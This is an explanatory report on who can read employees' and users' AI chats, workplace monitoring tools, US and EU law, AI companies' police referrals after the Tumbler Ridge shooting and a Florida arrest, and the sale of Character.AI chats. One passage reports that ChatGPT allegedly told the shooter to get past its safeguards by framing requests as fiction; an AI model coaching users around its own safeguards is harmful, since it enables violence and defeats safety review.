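Few workplaces have anyone like a school counsellor to receive alerts from the company's AI assistant, so a worrying message is more likely to reach IT, compliance or human resources first.

### What the main products let an employer see

All the main business assistants keep chats for some time. They differ in who can open them and in how much the company has to set up first.

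| Product | Kept by default | Who can get at the text | What the company has to set up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | Prompts and answers; a log of use if auditing is on | IT administrators with search tools; reviewers of alerts | Misconduct alerts and their reviewers |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Chats; compliance logs for 30 days | Anyone with a key that includes messages | The key, which only a workspace owner can authorise |
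| ChatGPT Business | Each member's own chat history | Other members only if the user shares a chat | No export of the workspace's data is available |
| Claude Enterprise | Chats, with no time limit unless the company sets one | The primary owner, through an export; anyone with a suitable key | The key, after the primary owner turns the feature on |
| Gemini app for business | Chats, for 18 months | Administrators and legal staff who use Google Vault | Vault accounts, and any rule that keeps chats longer |

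A record of use is much less intrusive than the text of the conversations. Microsoft says its audit log shows who used Copilot, when, in which app and with which files, but identifies messages only by number. The prompts and answers are stored in Exchange, the employer's mail system, where they are available for audits and legal searches. Anthropic says Claude's audit logs also leave out what people wrote, but the primary owner, who has the most control over the employer's account, can export it separately.

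Employees may not realize that their employer can sometimes read chats they have deleted or locked. If a company has placed a legal hold on Gemini chats, a chat that an employee deletes disappears from her view but stays visible to Vault administrators (Google, 2026). OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* warns that locking a ChatGPT chat with a PIN doesn't keep it out of the employer's logs. Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* says that an employer can't recover the content of a Claude chat that an employee has deleted, but the employer may already have copied the chat to its own archive.

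The makers tell staff about this access in general terms. Microsoft tells Copilot Chat users that their IT administrator can view logged prompts and answers. OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* repeats a notice that employees get when their employer sets up their account, and Anthropic's *Who owns and manages the data of my team?* does the same for Claude. None of these companies promises in its notice to tell an employee when someone opens her chats. OpenAI also warns that an account an employee manages herself may later come under her employer's control, for example if the employer claims its email domain. Google says conversations with Gemini inside Docs and Gmail are "visible only to you". The sentence is about colleagues who share a file, but an employee could easily take it as a promise about her employer.

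Many employees probably don't know how much their employer can see. In a 2023 survey by the American Psychological Association, 51% of US workers said they were aware that their employer used technology to monitor them. The question covered all kinds of monitoring, so the share who know that an administrator can export their AI chats may well be lower. In September 2026, Illingworth wrote in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* that no employer had been shown to have disciplined someone for what they typed into a company AI tool. That may be because employers rarely look at the chats, or because employees never learn what their manager has read.

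### The case for access and the case against it

Employers have good reasons to want some access, since they have to protect clients' information, keep evidence for lawsuits and, in finance, supervise some staff communications. *Is It Safe to Use ChatGPT for Work?* (Illingworth, 2026) describes how staff at the Dutch municipality of Eindhoven uploaded residents' personal data to public AI websites in autumn 2025, including documents from youth care. Dutch media later reported more than 1,000 documents in a single month. The council asked OpenAI to delete the files but got no confirmation that it had. Such use may be common. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) covers a survey in which two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using banned AI tools.

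Employees can reply that an assistant collects things an employer has no business knowing. Illingworth's examples include health questions, a job application and a grievance about a manager. An employee who fears that her manager will read such things may stop asking for help, or may put a client's file into a private chatbot on her phone, which would give the company less control over its data. Employers can tell staff to keep private matters in private accounts, as OpenAI also advises. That works for planning a holiday, but people often mention what is going on in their lives to explain a work request.

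Eindhoven's council found the problem by checking a sample of its outgoing data traffic, so no manager had to read everyone's chats. The employers' case therefore supports access for particular tasks, by the people who do them, but not browsing by managers.

### Three purposes and their recipients

**Protecting company data** is a job for security staff. Often they don't need a report, because the software can stop the leak. Microsoft lets companies block Copilot prompts that contain sensitive information such as card numbers. It supplies a default policy in simulation mode, which tests the rule without enforcing it. Anthropic's *Compliance API* describes a similar option, in which the company's server receives each prompt before Claude does and can reject it. If sensitive data still gets through, security staff need to know the file, the time, the account and the rule that the prompt broke.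 They rarely need the rest of the conversation.

**Investigating misconduct** calls for a named investigator who is neither the employee's manager nor involved in the complaint. Microsoft's tool for this, Communication Compliance, has several good safeguards. It separates the administrators who write the rules from the investigators who read the messages, replaces names with pseudonyms by default, and requires a person to review a message before anyone acts on it. An administrator also has to create the alert policy and choose its reviewers. But Microsoft says the reviewer then sees the full text of the message that set off the alert, and it also explains how to collect every AI conversation in the company to "get a feel" for how people use the tools. An investigator should start from a specific allegation and search only for that. Google Vault doesn't enforce this limit, because opening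 a case file there doesn't restrict what the user can search.

Pseudonyms also protect employees less than they seem to. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that analysts using its separate insider risk tool would be able to read prompts and answers linked to a risk while the names stayed hidden. The change is on by default, and Microsoft listed it as having no impact on users. heise's *Microsoft Purview* called combining this with privacy protection a "square circle". That is a little harsh, since only authorised analysts can reveal a name and the system logs their access. But an analyst can still identify an employee from the text of a prompt if it includes a detail like "as the only nurse on the Leeds site".

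These products are worst at **helping a distressed employee**. Reports of distress should usually go to an employee assistance programme, a confidential counselling service that the employer pays for and an outside company often runs. Microsoft's ready-made policy for Copilot checks for attempts to manipulate the AI and for copyrighted material. Microsoft includes a self-harm classifier in a different template, which covers messages in Teams and Viva Engage. A company can add such a classifier to its Copilot policy, but if it uses the ready-made policy unchanged, it may not learn that an employee is suicidal. For messages that colleagues report, Microsoft suggests reviewers such as a compliance officer, a risk officer or human resources, none of whom is a counsellor.

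Microsoft also treats workplace stress as a possible precursor to sabotage or data leaks. If a company links its message alerts to the insider risk tool, anyone who sends five or more potentially risky messages within 24 hours automatically comes under closer monitoring. If an employee sends 100 harmless messages a day and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of them, she would reach five flags by chance about once in 290 days. A company with 1,000 such employees would therefore place three or four of them under closer monitoring every day. A lawyer working on an assault case would reach five flags much sooner, because her false flags would fall on the same days. An employee who sends angry messages because she is exhausted needs support, but this system refers her to people who look for theft.

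### What the law allows

The US Wiretap Act forbids intercepting electronic communications, but has two exceptions that help employers. One applies if a party to the communication consents, and an employee may consent by using a system after a clear notice. The other lets the provider of a service intercept messages when necessary to run the service or protect the provider's rights or property. Courts have mostly held that "intercept" means capturing a message during transmission, so exporting stored chats falls under the Stored Communications Act instead. That Act allows access that the service's provider authorises. In *Fraser v. Nationwide* (2003), a federal appeals court let an insurer search an agent's email on its own system. Checking each prompt on a server before it reaches the model looks more like interception than exporting chats later does, so an employer that checks prompts this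 way depends more on its notice.

States add their own rules. In California, recording a confidential conversation requires every party's consent. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal judge there let a suit proceed over Google software that monitored customers' calls to other companies, because Google was allegedly capable of using the calls for its own purposes. A seller of workplace monitoring could face the same argument. New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to give notice of electronic monitoring, but their laws don't specify who inside the company may read the results. In October 2025, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have restricted employers' use of automated systems in discipline and dismissal decisions.

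The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who organise, though not supervisors. An employer may not punish someone for joining a union, spy on organising, or give employees the impression that it is spying. In *Stericycle* (2023), the board that enforces the Act ruled that if a workplace rule could reasonably discourage employees from organising, the employer must show a legitimate and substantial interest that a narrower rule couldn't serve. In a 2022 memo, the board's general counsel proposed stricter limits on electronic monitoring, but her successor withdrew it in February 2025. The ban on spying still applies, so an employer would find it very hard to defend an alert triggered by the word "union".

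The Americans with Disabilities Act lets an employer ask staff about a disability only if the question is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The employer must keep the answers in separate, confidential medical files. Managers may learn about necessary work restrictions or adjustments, and first-aid and safety staff may learn of a condition that could require emergency treatment. These duties may not cover what an employee volunteers. In *EEOC v. Thrivent Financial* (2012), a worker told the company about his migraines to explain an absence, and an appeals court held that the company had no duty under the Act to keep this confidential, because it hadn't made a medical inquiry. A remark to the company's assistant is probably volunteered too. An alert designed to find signs of illness is closer to an inquiry, but whether a court would treat it as one is unclear.

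HIPAA restricts what a health plan may share with the employer that sponsors it. Before the plan gives the employer identifiable health information for running the plan, the employer must certify that it won't use the information for employment decisions. The plan's documents must also name the staff, or classes of staff, who may see it. An employee assistance programme that provides counselling often counts as a health plan, so HIPAA may protect what an employee tells the programme's counsellor. The assistant should give her the programme's phone number and leave the conversation to the counsellor, because if she had a counselling session in the company's chatbot, the employer rather than the plan would hold what she said.

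European law comes closer to a general test. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company had dismissed an engineer after recording his Yahoo Messenger chats, including messages to his brother and fiancée about his health and sex life. The European Court of Human Rights ruled 11 to 6 that Romania's courts had failed to protect his private life, and it listed the factors national courts should consider in such cases.

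| Factor | What it means for a company assistant |
|---|---|
| Clear notice in advance | The notice should say that someone may read the text |
| Extent of the monitoring, and how many people see the results | A list of files intrudes less than whole chats |
| Legitimate reasons | Reading content needs a stronger reason than logging use |
| Less intrusive methods | If blocking a prompt is enough, nobody should read the chat |
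| Consequences for the employee | Dismissal needs more justification than a reminder |
| Safeguards | Nobody opens the text unless the notice covered this |

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as relying on biometric data, such as a voice or a face, so the ban doesn't cover judging emotions from the content of written text, according to the European Commission's guidelines. An employer may not use an assistant's voice mode to detect stress in how staff speak, but the Act doesn't stop it from searching typed chats for signs of despair. Data protection law still applies to those searches, and gives special protection to information about health and union membership.

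### A client file, a drinking problem and a union

An account manager at an American insurance company asks the company's AI assistant to cut a client file to one page. She adds that she can't concentrate because she has been drinking every night since the reorganisation, and that she will join the union on Friday. The table shows what the assistant should report to each possible recipient.

| Fact | Security | Human resources | Manager | Assistance programme |
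|---|---|---|---|---|
| The client file | File, time, account and rule, if she broke a rule | Nothing, unless an investigator finds misconduct | Nothing | Nothing |
| The drinking | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Whatever she decides to tell it |
| The plan to join a union | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

If the company allows client files in the assistant, she has done nothing wrong and there is nothing to report. If this file was prohibited, security staff can learn most of what they need from the audit log without reading her message. If they have to open the chat to check whether she pasted in more client data, the software should show them only the passage that broke the rule, much as HIPAA's minimum necessary standard would require of a clinic. If the software can't do that, the analyst will also see the details about the drinking and the union and must leave them out of the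 report. If the file turns out to be one of forty that she copied before leaving for a competitor, the case goes to the named investigator, who still doesn't need to know about either.

Telling human resources about the drinking, even so that it can help, would give the employee reason to suspect that any later warning about her work is really about alcohol, and the company would have to prove otherwise. Her manager can already see whether her work is late and can talk to her about that. The assistant should give her the programme's number and explain that her employer won't learn whether she calls, if that is true. If she needs time off for treatment, she can ask human resources herself. Her answers to its medical questions would then be legally confidential, which her remark to the assistant probably isn't.

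Nobody should be told the fact about the union. It isn't evidence of danger or misconduct, and a manager who learned of it would struggle to prove that it hadn't affected the employee's next performance review. The company should also keep it out of summaries and risk scores, where it could reach her manager without anyone deciding to send it.

A different job could change the answer about the drinking. If she drove a company van and wrote at seven in the morning that she was still drunk, someone would have to stop her from driving. The AI system should tell the safety officer on duty that she may be unfit to drive today, but leave out the earlier weeks of drinking. The officer should talk to her before taking any other step, because she may have been joking or already called in sick.

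If an employee wrote to an AI system that she was going to kill herself that night, giving her a number to call wouldn't be enough. A company that chooses to look for such messages needs a trained person on call who can phone her and, if she doesn't answer, send emergency services to her home. That person needs her name, her address and what she wrote about suicide, but her manager only needs to know that she won't be at work the next day.

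## Reporting to the police

Police officers can take away a gun or guard someone a user has threatened, which no parent, counsellor or manager can do. They can also arrest the user, and a company can't withdraw a referral once the police have acted on it. In the two best-known cases so far, OpenAI did not report a user who later killed eight people, and Anthropic reported a user who then faced up to 15 years in prison.

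### Tumbler Ridge and what OpenAI changed

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that the software scans for misuse, including use that may further violence. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer the case to police because, according to Global News, it had not identified "credible or imminent planning". The teenager opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI told the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) about the first account only after the killings.

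A ban is a weak response to someone who may be planning an attack. It shows them that the company has noticed and ends the conversations reviewers could have followed, but it alerts nobody who could check on them. A referral would have given the RCMP almost eight months' notice. Officers might have found a reason to remove guns from the house, or they might have left after a teenager told them she was writing a story.

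After Canadian ministers called its executives to Ottawa, OpenAI described its changes in a letter of 26 February to the AI minister, Evan Solomon. It wrote that it had made its referral criteria more flexible several months earlier, because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of planned violence. Mental health and behavioural experts now help it with difficult cases. Reuters' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026) reports that the company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of repeat violators. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports OpenAI's statement that it would have referred the shooter's messages under the new protocol. Osman's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (2026) reported in March that Solomon wanted the company to reassess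 every message it had flagged in the past year.

The wording of OpenAI's standard has hardly changed. The law professor Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, quotes the standard OpenAI applied to the shooter's account as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI's April 2026 notice still requires an imminent and credible risk, and adds only that the user need not state the target, means or timing. The shooter's messages did not meet the standard in 2025 but would meet it now, so users can learn little from the wording about what OpenAI will report.

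Victims' families, survivors and witnesses have sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in California. *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* (Global News) reports 37 claims. *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reports that teachers and students at the school were among those who filed the 30 claims in September. *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation. The province has also sued. OpenAI replied that British Columbia's courts should hear the cases, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026).

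The California court still had the shooter's chats on 3 December, when it ordered the release of most of them. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) gives the release date as 8 December and says the judge held back passages about making weapons. The magazine *Mother Jones* has already reported that ChatGPT told the shooter how to get around its safeguards by calling her scenarios fictional. If so, reviewers can't safely dismiss a chat just because the user says it is a story.

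OpenAI faces related suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A victim's widow sued in May 2026 (Martin, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, 2026), and Florida's attorney general sued in June (WGCU, *Florida Attorney General Uthmeier says state files suit against OpenAI*, 2026). These suits mainly attack what ChatGPT told its users, while the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs also blame the company for not calling the police. Altman has written to the town that he is "deeply sorry" the company didn't call. Such lawsuits give companies a strong reason to report more. A user reported needlessly is probably less likely to sue than a bereaved family, because she has usually lost much less and may never find out who reported her.

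### The Florida arrest

On 26 September 2026, a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly wrote to Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Kresak, 2026) quotes a fuller version in which she says she will do it right now. The next day she wrote that she had got a new gun, according to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on the arrest report. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and the company's reviewers read them and contacted law enforcement. Deputies detained her at home without incident.

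She told them she used AI like a "diary". On 30 September, prosecutors filed a felony charge that carries a maximum sentence of 15 years (IBTimes UK, *Florida Woman Faces Up to 15 Years*, 2026). The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant answers the charge, for 2 November. News outlets don't appear to have reported the outcome.

The referral is easy to defend given the information the reviewers had. The messages named a target, a time and a weapon. A reviewer who read both messages would also have known that she hadn't attacked when she said she would, but a new gun makes that less reassuring. The arrest doesn't prove that the referral saved lives, because she might not have attacked anyone.

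The choice of recipient is a separate problem, because the sheriff's office was the target of the threat and one of its detectives took over the investigation. The office clearly deserved a warning, but deputies who think someone wants to shoot them aren't the best people to decide whether the threat was serious. A company in this position could warn the target and ask a state or federal agency to investigate.

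### What US law permits and what it requires

The Stored Communications Act bars the providers it covers from voluntarily disclosing what their users write, except in listed cases, including emergencies. The emergency exception requires a good-faith belief that disclosure can't wait, and it covers only messages that relate to the danger. It permits disclosure but doesn't require it, so OpenAI didn't break this law by staying silent in June 2025. A provider may also disclose messages to protect its own rights or property, or give the police messages it found inadvertently that appear to concern a crime. A company that runs software to look for threats would struggle to argue that it found them inadvertently.

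Congress wrote the Act in 1986 for early email and data storage, and it may not cover chatbots. Some of its protection for stored content applies only if the provider isn't authorized to use the content for other services, and chatbot makers often train their models on chats. The Canadian Press reports that OpenAI cited the Act in the Tumbler Ridge cases as a reason to keep the shooter's chats sealed, but the judge found that the company had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT. Her decision was about court records, so another court could reach a different view on referrals. If the Act doesn't apply, its ban on volunteering messages and the exceptions to that ban don't either, and a company's own policies become the main limit on what it can give the police.

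The duty to report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC is much stricter, because it applies whether or not anyone is in immediate danger. Since 2024 the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and the online enticement of minors. The law doesn't require providers to search. If it did, courts might treat them as government agents, and defendants could challenge the evidence as the product of a warrantless search.

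Experience with this duty is a warning for anyone who wants a similar one for violence. Cheon and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Grossman and colleagues, which found that the reports had quality problems and that police forces could not keep up with them. Threats would probably cause more trouble, because an image of abuse is usually illegal whatever the sender meant by it, whereas "I could kill him" can be either a threat or a complaint about a football coach.

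### Tarasoff and a duty to warn

In 1969 a student told a psychologist at the University of California that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify. The psychologist told the campus police, who detained the student briefly and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and two months later he killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence to another person must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

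The police already knew about the danger in that case, so the judgment is as much about whom to tell as about whether to tell anyone. California has since narrowed the therapist's liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police.

In 2026 the legal scholar Lior proposed that AI companies could owe a similar duty to protect or warn. Cheon and colleagues describe the proposed duty as narrow and case by case. The argument for it is strong when a company's reviewers have read a credible threat and nobody else knows about it. Under current US law the company can decide to do nothing, and the person under threat has no say in that decision.

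Critics can reply that the company's reviewers, unlike a therapist, can't ask the user what he meant. The company may not be able to warn anyone, because it doesn't know who "my landlord" is, though the police could find out. Liability would also push companies to refer doubtful cases, since a needless referral does them little harm. Geist argues for more transparency about companies' practices rather than more police reporting.

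Some evidence suggests that such duties can backfire. In 2014 the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states with and without mandatory duties on therapists and estimated that the duties raised homicides by about 5%, perhaps because patients said less or therapists avoided dangerous patients. But states that adopted a duty may differ in other ways, and a chatbot can't avoid a patient, so we can infer little from the estimate about the size of any effect on AI users.

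The effects of the duty depend on whether it covers what a company should have known or only what its reviewers concluded. The first version would make companies scan everything and refer many cases to the police. The second would have covered Tumbler Ridge only if the final decision had belonged to the employees who wanted to call the police, and it would give companies a reason to employ fewer reviewers. De Mello Barreto proposed in 2025 that any legal duty to report misuse should come with legal process, independent oversight, and limits on the data and its uses.

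Canada's government put pressure on OpenAI before the country had any law on referrals to enforce. The justice minister threatened legislation in February 2026, and *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) urged ministers to include chatbots in a planned law on online harms. Parliament may have passed a law since then, so anyone who handles Canadian users' chats should check. In the European Union, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly if they become aware of information that suggests a crime threatening someone's life or safety. A chatbot that stores users' chats may count as a hosting service, but this isn't settled.

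### Eight criteria for a justified referral

Cheon and colleagues derived eight criteria for judging a company's decision to refer a user to the police where the law leaves that decision to the company. They drew mostly on three sets of US rules: HIPAA's serious-threat rule, the Stored Communications Act's emergency exception, and California's rules for psychotherapists. They classed each criterion as required, presumptive or recommended. A company can't justify a referral that fails a required criterion. It can set aside a presumptive one only under a narrow exception that it has published in advance. Recommended criteria protect users further, but a referral can be justified without them.

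| Criterion | Strength | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | All three sets of rules |
| 2. Imminence | Presumptive | All three in some form; the exception is the researchers' own |
| 3. An identifiable person, place or group at risk | Presumptive | California's rules only |
| 4. A judgement based on facts, human review, and published deciding factors | Required | The first part from all three; the other two parts are the researchers' own |
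| 5. A suitable recipient, with self-harm kept from the police | Recommended | The researchers' own |
| 6. Only the necessary information | Required | HIPAA and the Stored Communications Act |
| 7. Separate control over using the chat to punish the user | Recommended, for the state | By analogy with limits on the criminal use of treatment records |
| 8. Notice in advance, and telling the user afterwards | Advance notice required; later notice recommended | HIPAA for the first; the second is the researchers' own |

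The strength of each condition depends on the researchers' judgment as well as on how many of the three rules include it. Human review is required, although none of the rules includes it, because a referral can lead to an arrest that nobody can undo. Imminence is only presumptive, although all three rules include it, because requiring it in every case would exclude a user who has bought a gun for an attack but hasn't set a date. Both choices are sensible, but a company that follows the emergency exception to the letter could fail the researchers' test.

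The requirement that a company publish which facts decide a referral, such as a target, a weapon or a date, is too strict as stated. None of the six companies examined publishes this, so none could currently justify telling the police about anyone, including a user who writes that he is outside his ex-wife's house with a knife. It would be better to treat publication as a duty the company owes all its users, and to judge each referral by the danger, the evidence and the review.

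### What the companies' documents disclose

The researchers then applied seven of the eight criteria to the six companies' 27 public documents. They left out criterion 7 because it binds the state. Three of the researchers independently judged 48 items, eight for each company, because they scored the two kinds of notice separately. The table shows their main findings on when each company makes referrals.

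| Company | Harm | Imminence | Whose safety | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Life or physical safety | Needed | Other people's | Police, but not for self-harm |
| Meta | Listed with property, fraud and other grounds | One example among several grounds | The user's or others' | Police and others |
| Microsoft | Death or serious injury, and crimes against the company, its staff or its customers | One ground of several | Any person's | Police |
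| Anthropic | Serious harm to any person or to property | Not mentioned | Any person's | Government and police |
| xAI | Personal safety, rights and property | Not mentioned | Any person's | Not named |
| Google | Rights, property or safety | Not mentioned | Google's, its users' or the public's | Not named |

No company requires an identifiable target. OpenAI comes closest to publishing a full procedure, but it doesn't say what "structured criteria" its staff use to rate the risk.

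The three evaluators agreed on 41 of the 48 judgements, or 85%, and settled the other seven by majority. They agreed for every company on five of the eight items, several of which were easy because most companies had written nothing relevant. On the other three items (severity, information limits and advance notice), they agreed on 11 of 18 judgements. All three helped write the study and worked from the same guidelines, so their agreement shows that they applied the guidelines consistently, but not that the guidelines are right.

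How much OpenAI can report depends heavily on which of its documents prevails. Its safety notice of April 2026 limits referrals to imminent risks to other people. Its privacy policy, updated in September, still lets it share data with governments to protect its property or if it decides someone has broken its terms. In one document, Microsoft likewise promises to report only "limited information", but another lets it disclose the content of emails and files.

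Neither company says which text takes precedence. The evaluators first assumed that the broad clauses did, and on that reading no company limits referrals to serious or imminent danger, or limits the information it hands over. They later rejudged seven items, giving priority to the clauses written specifically for referrals. OpenAI then meets the criteria for severity and imminence, and Microsoft counts as limiting the information it hands over. All three evaluators agreed about OpenAI both times, so the wording of each document was clear enough, and the uncertainty is about how the documents fit together. OpenAI could remove that uncertainty by adding one sentence to its privacy policy.

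On either reading, no company publishes the deciding facts or promises to tell the user afterwards. Three other findings could change. Microsoft's stricter text may not cover Copilot. Anthropic mentions "imminent physical harm or death" only in its policy on government requests, which the evaluators set aside. Meta's phrase "based on our assessment" might mean that its staff decide on referrals.

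### Whether the danger must be imminent

A company that waits for imminent danger avoids reporting people for what they might do one day. It also involves the police only when their speed matters. The main argument against waiting is the Tumbler Ridge attack, which came almost eight months after the flagged chats. Imminence is also hard to judge, because a company sees only what users type, and few users say when they plan to act.

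Suppose reviewers escalate 1,000 cases of possible violence, and 49 of the users are really dangerous. In 100 cases the danger looks imminent, and 40 of those users are dangerous. In another 60 cases the users describe concrete preparations but give no date, and six of them are dangerous. In the remaining 840 cases, three users are dangerous.

| Rule | Referrals | Dangerous users reported | Harmless users reported |
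|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent danger only | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Also concrete preparations | 160 | 46 | 114 |
| All escalated cases | 1,000 | 49 | 951 |

Adding the cases with preparations finds one dangerous user for every ten extra referrals. If the feared attack is a mass shooting, that rate just passes the sending rule's threshold for the police. Dropping the requirement altogether finds one for every 280, which is very hard to defend. Cheon and colleagues propose an intermediate exception, for users whose means and preparations are evident and who, a reviewer has confirmed, intend to attack and have a realistic possibility of doing so.

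OpenAI's new criterion does not require a user to state a target, means or timing, but it does not specify what evidence is needed instead, so it could fall anywhere between the second and third rows. *Mother Jones* reported that the shooter showed ChatGPT an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer. That would count as preparation under the researchers' exception, but a referral in June 2025 could have included it only if it was already in the chats.

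A Canadian Supreme Court decision suggests another way to define imminence. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a man awaiting sentence told a psychiatrist hired by his own lawyer about a detailed plan to kidnap and kill sex workers in one district of Vancouver. The court allowed the psychiatrist to disclose the danger. It required a sense of urgency, but accepted that the danger could be some time in the future. Reviewers could apply this standard more easily than a rule about dates, by asking whether waiting another week would be reckless.

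### Whether the target must be identifiable

*Smith v. Jones* also shows that a victim can be identifiable without a name, because the court accepted a group of people in a particular place. Cheon and colleagues similarly count places and groups as identifiable targets. A teenager who threatens "everyone in my school" has identified a target if the company can find out which school.

California's rule makes sense for therapists, who may have to warn the victim and so need to know who it is. Knowing the victim matters less for a referral, since the police can start by visiting the person who wrote the threat. A company that insisted on a specific target would have to ignore a user who has a rifle and writes that he'll choose the crowd when he gets there. A missing target is still a reason for doubt, because people who are only venting tend to be vague. If a user writes "I want to kill them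 all" but mentions no weapon, plan or date, the company should therefore offer support and make no referral, which is also what the researchers would do.

### Whether self-harm should go to the police

OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it was "currently" not referring self-harm cases to the police. CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* explains that ChatGPT gives suicidal users the number of a helpline, such as 988 in the US or Samaritans in the UK. The other five companies' documents don't rule out sending chats about self-harm to the police. HIPAA's serious-threat rule also lets clinics send them, so Cheon and colleagues only recommend against it.

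The police are a poor recipient for reports about suicide risk because suicide isn't a crime in most countries and officers can't provide treatment. In a 2019 study of software that predicts suicide from social media posts, Marks warned that the software's alerts could lead to confrontations with the police or needless involuntary hospitalisation. Saltz and Leibowicz added in 2026 that coercive intervention can deter people from seeking help.

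Later evidence on police welfare checks, in which officers visit someone to see whether they are safe, is mostly indirect. *The Washington Post*'s database of people American police have shot dead since 2015 records signs of mental illness in about one case in five. It doesn't include the number of welfare checks that end safely, so it can't be used to estimate the risk of a single visit.

Cities have also tried sending health workers instead of police to some emergency calls. Denver began sending a clinician and a paramedic in 2020, and Dee and Pyne estimated in 2022 that reports of the minor offences the programme targeted fell by 34%, with no detectable rise in violent crime. This suggests that police needn't attend every such call, but the programme didn't take calls that involved weapons or violence, and the study didn't measure suicides.

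A crisis service should be the default recipient, and its counsellors can call for an ambulance if the user won't accept help. This isn't always enough. If a user has taken an overdose and stopped replying, somebody has to go to the door, and in many places only the emergency dispatcher can arrange that. The company should ask for medical help and say that the user is a danger to herself and, if true, that she has no weapon. The dispatcher may still send police officers.

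The hardest case is a man who writes that he will kill his family and then himself. Cheon and colleagues would refer the danger to the family to the police, send the risk of suicide to crisis support, and limit the police referral to the threat to others. Leaving out the suicide threat could get someone killed, because officers who don't know that the man wants to die may misread what he does when they arrive, or shout orders at someone who hopes they will shoot. The police need to know about the suicide threat, but not about private matters such as debts or an affair.

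### Whether words typed only to an AI can be a crime

The Florida prosecution depends on whether a message to Claude legally counts as a threat. Under Florida Statute 836.10, anyone who threatens in writing, on paper or online, to kill or injure someone or to carry out a mass shooting commits a second-degree felony. According to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026), the law applies only if the threat is made in a way that another person may view it.

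Prosecutors can argue that Anthropic's staff may view chats, that the company discloses this in its policies, and that a staff member did view this one. The defence can answer that nobody would have seen the message if the company hadn't gone looking for it. The prosecutors' reading would also make a diary saved to an online storage service a threat whenever the provider's staff could open the file. By contrast, FDLE's *Virginia Woman Arrested for Making Threats to Florida Officials* (2026) describes a more ordinary threat case, also in Florida, in which investigators arrested a woman over letters that had reached a state representative and an employee of a sheriff's office.

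The US Constitution also limits when the state can punish a threat. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that the speaker must have been at least reckless, meaning that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as threatening violence. A woman who thought of the chat as a diary may not have considered other readers at all. A jury might not believe her, though, particularly as many people now know that AI companies scan chats.

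The more clearly Anthropic tells users that its staff may read their chats and call the police, the easier it is for a prosecutor to show that a user knew someone might see a threat. Users still need the notice, because without it they can't decide what to write. Legislators could keep the notice from making users easier to prosecute by stating that a company's own safety review doesn't count as another person viewing the message. Prosecutors could still charge someone who sent the threat to its target or began to prepare an attack, and the police could still visit a user whose chats suggested real danger.

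## Preventing reports and chats from being used for other purposes

A company may keep a flagged chat for years after the danger has passed. In that time the company may be sold, change its policy or receive a court order, and someone may then use the chat for a purpose the user never considered. In late 2026 a bankruptcy court in Delaware had to decide whether a company could sell millions of such chats.

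### The sale of Character.AI

Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI app, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Bankrupt companies sell their assets to pay creditors, and Character.AI's assets included a huge store of private conversations. On 14 November, the company chose an opening bidder for the app and its data. The bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had been set up the day before, and it offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. The judge made Character.AI reveal who was behind the bidder, and Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, names the New York investment firm Octave Advisors.

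The Character.AI offer covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). At $10 million, the whole package, including the brand and the AI models, would cost less than 50 cents an account. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the sale would also include internal risk scores for users the company had flagged. Even if the company made those scores to protect people, a new owner could use them to decide which users to advertise to or turn away.

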